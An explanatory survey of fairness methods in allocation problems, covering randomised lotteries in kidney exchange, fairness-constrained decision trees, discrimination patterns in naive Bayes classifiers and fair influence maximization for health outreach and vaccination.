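The Aristotelian rule loses almost no transplants because, in most pools, one plan had both the most transplants and the most hard-to-match patients. This surprised St-Arnaud and colleagues, who warn that their simulated pools may not be realistic. A similar rule did reduce the number of transplants in the 2021 experiments.

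The Nash criterion has the strongest results. Even on its own, it reduces transplants by less than 1%, and its worst plans have close to the maximum number. It also gives everyone who can be in some plan a positive chance, though perhaps a small one, because the score uses logarithms and a zero chance would make it minus infinity. St-Arnaud and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the Nash score over simply maximizing transplants, but they had to leave out the cases where maximizing transplants gave someone no chance and so scored minus infinity. The comparison therefore omits the patients whom the lottery helps most.

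Real data also suggest that more patients can be given a chance at a transplant with little reduction in the number of transplants. Chang and colleagues built 25 pools of 200 pairs from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a US program. With only two-way and three-way cycles, the largest plans included 47 patients on average. In about half of the pools, plans at most one patient short of the maximum were enough to give some chance of a transplant to everyone who could be in a cycle.

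### Training a network to produce plans

Column generation finds the few plans that a particular lottery needs. A program might instead want many varied, good plans, for example so that its staff can compare them. In *Learning to Build Solutions in Stochastic Matching Problems Using Flows*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2024) trained a neural network called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to produce such plans. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2023) describes GFlowNets as a way to sample varied candidates approximately in proportion to a reward.

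The network builds a plan by adding one cycle at a time. Training adjusts the probability of each step so that, for every sequence of steps leading to a plan $x$,

$$Z \times P(\text{building } x \text{ by these steps}) = R(x) \times P(\text{undoing the steps in reverse}),$$

where $R(x)$ is the plan's reward and $Z$ is a constant that the network also learns. A plan made of several cycles can arise in many orders, and the reverse probabilities keep it from coming up too often for that reason. Adding up the equation over all the orders shows that the network produces plan $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. In practice the equation holds only approximately.

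St-Arnaud and colleagues trained the network on pools of 50 pairs and tested it on pools of up to 200. They compared it with an integer programming solver and two simple methods, one adding cycles at random and the other favoring cycles by size. The figures are the average number of patients in a plan as a share of the maximum.

| Method | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
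| GFlowNet | 0.936 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Cycles by size | 0.841 | 0.821 | 0.706 |
| Random cycles | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.631 |

The network beats both simple methods, but a program that drew one of the network's plans for a pool of 200 pairs would lose 22% of transplants on average, far more than with the Nash or Rawlsian lotteries. A program could instead generate many plans and keep only the best. The experiment didn't measure fairness.

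A year later, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) published the full paper, *A Learning-Based Framework for Fair and Scalable Solution Generation in Kidney Exchange*. They added Q-learning and policy gradient methods, which are forms of reinforcement learning, and described how a single network can use extra input, called conditional information, to adapt its output to each case. They tested how close the plans came to the maximum, how varied they were and how well the methods handled pools of realistic size. They also used the plans to improve fairness and simulate a pool over time. They conclude that the approach effectively complements exact methods such as integer programming. It is more useful for generating varied plans and running fast simulations than for finding a fair lottery, which column generation already does quickly.

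### Is a fair draw enough?

A lottery makes patients' chances more equal, but it still leaves some with a kidney and others without. St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that people accept a fair procedure as a substitute for a fair outcome. They cite a 2005 study by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, whose evidence came from games involving lotteries, not from patients. They also expect patients to accept the risk of a bad draw because it is unlikely, but the worst-placed patients will probably get one.

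A better defense of the lottery, which doesn't depend on how patients feel, is that when several plans are equally good, the alternative is the solver's arbitrary pick. This defense is weaker when the lottery includes smaller plans. If the lottery picks the four-patient plan in the example, patients 2 and 3 go without a kidney so that patient 4 can have one, and patient 4 may be no sicker than they are. Only the Aristotelian criterion uses any medical information about the patients beyond compatibility. But if smaller plans were excluded, patient 4 would never be selected, simply because the only swap available to them is with pair 1.

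Another objection is that equalizing individual chances ignores race and gender. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, propose that patients who are equally hard to match because of their antibodies should have the same average chance whatever their race or gender. They don't compare overall rates because women who have given birth are more likely to have many antibodies. Equalizing overall rates for men and women could require choosing more of these women over men who are just as hard to match.

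In simulated pools of 80 white and 20 non-white pairs, a strict version of the rule reduced the total benefit by 6.3%, and a looser version reduced it by 0.7%. For the most sensitized patients, the strict version allowed a gap of about 6 percentage points between the groups' average chances, compared with 25 points under the looser version. The strict version's loss in these simulations is much larger than the loss of under 1% that their theory predicts for very large pools with realistic blood types.

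Zhang and colleagues use a lottery to carry out this rule. It limits the difference between two groups' average selection probabilities, so a program could add it to any of the lotteries above. But it can conflict with individual fairness. Racial groups differ in their mix of blood types, and patients with type O can receive kidneys only from type O donors. Equalizing the groups' averages may therefore mean giving a patient in one group a better chance than a patient in another group who has the same blood type and antibodies.

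*Fairness Without Discrimination*, a paper in *Decision Analysis*, proposes individual priorities instead. The method estimates each pair's chance of inclusion when the program ignores fairness, then uses these chances to set priorities in an optimization that balances fairness against the number of transplants. The paper reports much more equal access with no loss of expected benefit and no harm to the program's performance over time. Priorities are easier to fit into existing point systems than a lottery. But if two patients have the same estimated chance and only one can get a kidney, the program still needs another way to choose between them.

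### Pools that change over time

All the figures above compare a lottery with the most transplants possible in a single round. That may be the wrong baseline, because a program that maximizes transplants in each round doesn't necessarily maximize them over several years.

Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues (2023), in *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs*, simulated the Canadian program, which selects transplants by a point system every four months. They used the simulation to learn point values that would make access more equal between patients with different antibody levels. Compared with the Canadian rules, their best version raised the fairness score by 10%, reduced waiting times by 24% and increased the number of transplants by 6%, so a fairer rule can lead to more transplants over the long run.

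Unexpectedly, giving non-directed donors a negative weight, so that the program uses them only when the benefit is large enough, improved the results more than all the points for patients combined. When Carvalho and colleagues added only this penalty to the Canadian rules, or to a rule that maximizes transplants, the results were about as good as with the learned points. Much of the apparent gain from fairness therefore comes from saving scarce donors for better chains. The simulation leaves out patients who die or withdraw, because reliable figures were not available.

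Chang and colleagues tested lotteries in a changing pool. They treated their 25 real-data pools as monthly arrivals, in 30 random orders, and allowed cycles of up to three pairs. A lottery that prioritized raising the lowest chances shortened the average wait of patients who got a kidney from 2.94 months to 2.80, and the 90th percentile from 8.0 months to 7.5, without changing the number of transplants. These gains are small, but they suggest that lotteries don't lengthen waits.

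Randomly shuffling the order of the solver's variables and constraints each month did just as well. In single rounds, however, the optimized lottery was fairer. Compared with shuffling, it moved about 2.7% of the total selection probability from better-placed to worse-placed patients. Shuffling also has no guarantee, and it changed nothing in the school example with the twins.

Kidney exchange programs appear to use neither method. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe current policies as all-or-nothing, and in 2026 Chang and colleagues still described programs as relying on integer programs that return one solution. Chang and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pairs' labels before running the solver would be more convenient for programs to adopt. In their tests, this gave nearly the same chances as shuffling the integer program itself.

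## How are fairness constraints put into decision trees and other allocation problems?

In kidney exchange, an integer program picks the patients directly. Researchers also use integer programs to choose a rule that will later decide many people's cases. One such rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. In a lender's tree, the first question might be whether an applicant has a job, and the next whether they have missed a payment. Each path ends at a leaf labeled "approve" or "refuse".

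People can follow a small decision tree by hand, which makes it attractive for decisions about loans, bail or housing. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) compare models by their number of nodes. A tree with two levels of questions has 7, while a random forest, which combines many trees, had about 59,000 when they trained one to predict reoffending.

As of February 2026, the computer science bibliography DBLP listed no papers by Farnadi on decision trees. The tree methods below are other researchers' work.

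### Choosing a tree with an integer program

Traditional methods build a decision tree from the top down. At each point they choose the question that best separates the training examples, and they don't revise it later. An integer program chooses all the questions and answers together, so it can use a worse first question if that allows better ones later.

Jo and colleagues use a program with four kinds of variables. For each node $n$, feature $f$ and label $k$, $b_{nf}$ is 1 if the node splits on the feature, and $w_{nk}$ is 1 if it assigns the label. A third variable is 1 if the node assigns any label, which ends the path there. The $z$ variables trace each person in the training data through the tree. People start at the top, can only take the branch that matches their features, and finish at a label. The program maximizes the number of people who finish at the correct label.

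The $z$ variables also make it easy to limit the gap between groups. If $r_p$ is the share of group $p$ that the tree labels positive, it is a sum of $z$ variables divided by the size of the group. A maximum gap of $\delta$ between groups $p$ and $q$ is then a pair of linear constraints:

$$r_p - r_q \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_q - r_p \le \delta.$$

This works only if the program traces everyone through the tree. Jo and colleagues write that each person reaches exactly one label, but their printed constraint requires only that each person enter the tree at most once. Taken literally, it would let the solver meet the limit by leaving out people whom the tree wrongly labels positive, without lowering accuracy.

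Suppose a college wants a decision tree that predicts who will finish a course. It has records of 30 former students. Of the 20 from Northtown, 12 finished, and of the 10 from Southtown, 3 finished.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 3 |
| Northtown students it labels as finishers | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Southtown students it labels as finishers | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
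| Gap | 30 points | 10 points |

The program selects tree A when there is no fairness constraint. A limit of 10 points rules out tree A, so the program selects tree B, which rejects two Northtown students who finished and accepts one Southtown student who didn't.

Even a tree with no errors would break the limit, because the towns' actual finishing rates are 60% and 30%. The case for equal rates is stronger when the records are suspect. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019) gives the example of a company that never promotes women who perform as well as the men it promotes. A tree that perfectly predicted this company's past decisions would reproduce the discrimination.

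If the records are sound, the college might prefer equal opportunity, which compares the groups' positive rates only among people whose true outcome is positive. Suppose tree A makes both of its errors on Northtown students, rejecting one finisher and accepting one non-finisher. It then accepts 11 of the 12 Northtown finishers and all 3 Southtown finishers, a gap of 8 points. Tree B accepts 10 of the 12 Northtown finishers and all 3 Southtown finishers, a gap of 17 points. A 10-point limit on this gap would rule out tree B and keep tree A. Jo and colleagues' program can handle either definition once someone has chosen one.

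### Making the search faster

In 2019 Aghaei and colleagues put fairness in the objective instead of the constraints. Their program minimizes the error rate plus $\lambda$ times a measure of discrimination. If that measure were the gap in the table, tree B would have the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeded 1/6. A college couldn't know this threshold in advance, so it would have to try different values of $\lambda$. Aghaei and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 until discrimination in the training data fell below 0.01%. A limit is easier to use because the college can set the largest acceptable gap directly.

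Aghaei and colleagues' trees were on average more accurate and less discriminatory than those of earlier methods, but the solver's average time on three classification datasets ranged from 4.4 to 5.1 hours. The time limit was five hours, so many runs probably stopped before the solver had proved its tree optimal. An earlier heuristic took about a minute or less. Aghaei and colleagues argue that training is rarely urgent and that the finished tree makes a prediction in milliseconds.

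Jo and colleagues' program is at least ten times faster, but it could not solve many trees three levels deep to optimality in three hours. For a census dataset of about 30,000 people, they trained the trees on only 2,700. At the same level of disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees, though that average leaves out the lowest disparities, which the other methods rarely reached. The trees regularly had disparities below 5 percentage points on new data.

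Dynamic programming is much faster because it solves the branches separately. Once the first question has divided people into two sets, nothing that happens to one set affects the number of errors in the other. If $T(D, d)$ is the fewest errors that a tree of depth $d$ can make on dataset $D$, then

$$T(D,d) = \min_f \left\{ T(D_f, d-1) + T(D_{\bar f}, d-1) \right\},$$

where $D_f$ contains the people with feature $f$ and $D_{\bar f}$ those without it.

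A limit on the gap seems to rule this out, since a left branch that favors Northtown may be acceptable if the right branch favors Southtown. van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, get around the problem by rewriting the limit as two running totals. With $r_N$ and $r_S$ for the towns' positive rates, the constraints become

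$$r_N + (1 - r_S) \le 1 + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_S + (1 - r_N) \le 1 + \delta.$$

Leaves only add to these totals, so the search can discard a branch as soon as either total exceeds $1 + \delta$. Tree B just meets the 10-point limit, with totals of 1.1 and 0.9, while tree A exceeds it with a total of 1.3. For each branch, the search keeps every subtree that no other subtree beats on errors and both totals together, because the best choice depends on what the other branch contributes.

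This method was several orders of magnitude faster than both integer programs on 12 datasets, with trees up to three levels deep and a maximum gap of 1% in the training data. Integer programming is still useful for requirements that can't be broken down by branch.

### Groups within groups

A decision tree can treat men and women equally, and young and old people equally, while rejecting far too many young women. Adding a constraint for every combination of protected attributes soon becomes impractical. One of the US census datasets in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) has 12 such attributes, which define about 56 million subgroups.

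Němeček and colleagues add fairness constraints only as needed. The solver finds a classifier, and a second integer program searches for a subgroup that the classifier treats too differently from everyone else. If there is one, they add a constraint for that subgroup and solve again. Their experiments used linear classifiers and never needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups. The classifiers lost little accuracy, and on new data their unfairness was mostly less than 1.5 times the permitted level. The same procedure can also train trees.

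The guarantee is weak for small subgroups. In training, Němeček and colleagues multiplied a subgroup's gap in false positive rates by the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true outcome, and they usually limited the result to 0.01. If that share is 1% or less, even a gap of 100 percentage points stays within the limit. The weighting makes statistical sense because estimates for tiny subgroups are unreliable, but those subgroups may be the ones that most need protection.

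### Discrimination patterns

Farnadi had already helped to develop a similar strategy for naive Bayes classifiers. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) also alternates between training a model and searching for its worst fairness violations. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent of one another among people with the same outcome, so it treats each feature as separate evidence about the outcome. It can therefore make a prediction when some features are missing, for example because a loan applicant left part of the form blank.

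Choi and colleagues want to prevent a person's chances from changing sharply just because they disclosed a sensitive attribute. Let $d$ be a favorable decision, $x$ the sensitive information that someone discloses and $y$ whatever else the classifier knows about them. The degree of discrimination is

$$\Delta(x,y) = P(d \mid x,y) - P(d \mid y),$$

and $x$ and $y$ form a discrimination pattern if $|\Delta(x,y)|$ is greater than a threshold $\delta$.

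Their small example has one sensitive attribute, two other features and a threshold of 0.2. If the classifier has no other information about a person, disclosing the sensitive attribute changes the probability of a favorable decision by at most 0.109. If it has both other features, the change is at most 0.167. But if it has only one of them, disclosure can lower the probability by 0.225, which exceeds the threshold, and checking only complete records would miss this pattern.

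The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features, so Choi and colleagues use branch-and-bound search. It builds patterns one feature at a time and calculates an upper bound on the $\Delta$ that any extension of the current pattern could reach. If that bound is no higher than $\delta$, the search skips them.

The bound takes little computation because each feature in a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds of a favorable decision by its own fixed factor. A sensitive attribute that doubles the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, and one of 90% to 95%. The largest possible rise is about 17 points, from 41.4% to 58.6%. If the threshold is 0.2 and there are no other sensitive attributes to add, the search can stop there, whatever the other features are.

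The share of patterns the search examines depends on the dataset. In German credit records with 23 billion possible patterns, the search found the most discriminating one after examining fewer than one in ten million. COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, has only about 15,000 possible patterns, and some searches examined more than 80% of them.

To remove the patterns, Choi and colleagues repeat three steps:

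1. Find the model that best fits the data under the constraints so far. The solver guarantees only a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve the fit.
2. Search the new model for its worst patterns.
3. Add a constraint for each of them and return to the first step, stopping when the search finds none.

With a threshold of 0.1, the unconstrained COMPAS model had 2,695 patterns, and three constraints eliminated them all. The other two datasets had more than a million patterns and needed between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting models with that of models trained on "repaired" data, in which an earlier method altered the other features to remove their correlation with the sensitive ones.

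| Dataset | No fairness constraints | No discrimination patterns | Fully repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| Adult (income) | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.325 |
| German (credit risk) | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.688 |

Removing the patterns slightly improved accuracy on two datasets. This can happen because training maximizes the model's fit to all the data rather than the accuracy of its decisions. On the Adult data, full repair performed very poorly, and half-strength repair left more than a million patterns.

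Choi and colleagues' method protects small groups more strongly than Němeček and colleagues' measure does. The most discriminating pattern in COMPAS had a $\Delta$ of 0.42 but applied to only 0.02% of people. The method can use a pattern's frequency to decide which patterns to fix first, but the finished model has no patterns above the threshold, however rare.

However, the definition does not cover indirect discrimination. A classifier that ignores race but relies on postcode has no discrimination patterns involving race, even if it rejects one racial group far more often. Choi and colleagues prove that a model without patterns has approximately equal rates across groups, but they note that this holds only if the naive Bayes assumption is true. That assumption may well fail, because postcode and race are rarely independent. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* extends the search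 for patterns to a broader class of models that do not require such strong assumptions.

Farnadi also worked on neural networks, with a stricter rule that two people who differ only in sensitive attributes must get the same decision. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) uses a mixed-integer program to find pairs that break the rule and then retrains the network on them. To guarantee the rule for every possible input, it replaces the network's decision with the majority decision across all combinations of sensitive attributes the person could have.

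### Spreading information and vaccines

These methods all produce a rule for classifying people. Influence maximization selects people directly, as kidney exchange does, but the benefits also reach others. For example, a health service might train a few young people to pass on advice about HIV, and would want those who will reach the most others. If it considers only the total number reached, it may choose young people from the best-connected community and leave out minorities.

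Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020), in *A unifying framework for fairness-aware influence maximization*, express different notions of fairness as constraints in a mixed-integer program. A common way to write the basic problem is to simulate $m$ scenarios of who passes the message to whom. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the program chooses person $j$ as a leader, and $z_{is}$ be 1 if the message reaches person $i$ in scenario $s$. If $R_{is}$ is the set of people who could start a message that reaches $i$ in that scenario, and there is money for $k$ leaders, the task is to

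$$\text{maximize } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\sum_i z_{is}$$

$$\text{subject to } z_{is} \le \sum_{j \in R_{is}} y_j \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } s, \qquad \sum_j y_j \le k, \qquad y_j, z_{is} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The share of a group that the message reaches is an average of $z$ variables, so a limit on the gap between groups is linear, as it is for trees. For example, a community might have 80 people in a majority group, 20 in a minority, and money for two leaders. Two majority leaders would reach 60 people in the majority and nobody in the minority. One leader from each group would reach 40 people in the majority and 10 in the minority, which is half of each group. A limit of 10 percentage points on the gap selects the mixed pair, which reaches 10 fewer people in total, so the price of fairness is 10/60, or about 17%.

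Strict limits can also waste resources, according to *Fair Influence Maximization*, a 2021 paper by other researchers. If no choice of leaders could reach more than 5 of the 20 minority members, a 10-point limit would allow the program to reach at most 35% of the majority, or 28 people. The program would have to reject a plan that reached 40, even though rejecting it would do nothing for the minority. The empty kidney exchange plan that scored perfectly on equality had the same problem.

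The 2021 paper proposes maximizing a measure of social welfare instead. The measure uses isoelastic functions, under which a gain counts for more when it goes to a community that has less. Reaching more people always raises the score, so leaving people out never improves it. These functions include the logarithm, which the Nash criterion applies to individual patients.

Neophytou, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) applied influence maximization to vaccination in *Promoting Fair Vaccination Strategies through Influence Maximization*, a case study of the spread of COVID-19. It makes sense to vaccinate people who would infect many others, just as it makes sense to train people who would inform many others. But distributing doses fairly may not distribute protection fairly. Vaccinating bus drivers from a poor district might prevent more infections among passengers from richer districts than among the drivers'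 neighbors. This plan would look generous to the poor district under a constraint on doses, but a constraint on infections prevented might rule it out.

Farnadi has since studied whether language models can solve allocation problems. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, which she published with Fauchard, Carichon and Carvalho in 2025, is a benchmark that tests language models on many-to-one matching. In college admissions, for example, each student attends one college, each college takes many students, and both sides have preferences. The usual aim is a stable matching, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to what they were assigned. An exact algorithm guarantees a stable matching, but a language model's answer needs checking because one misplaced student can make the matching unstable.
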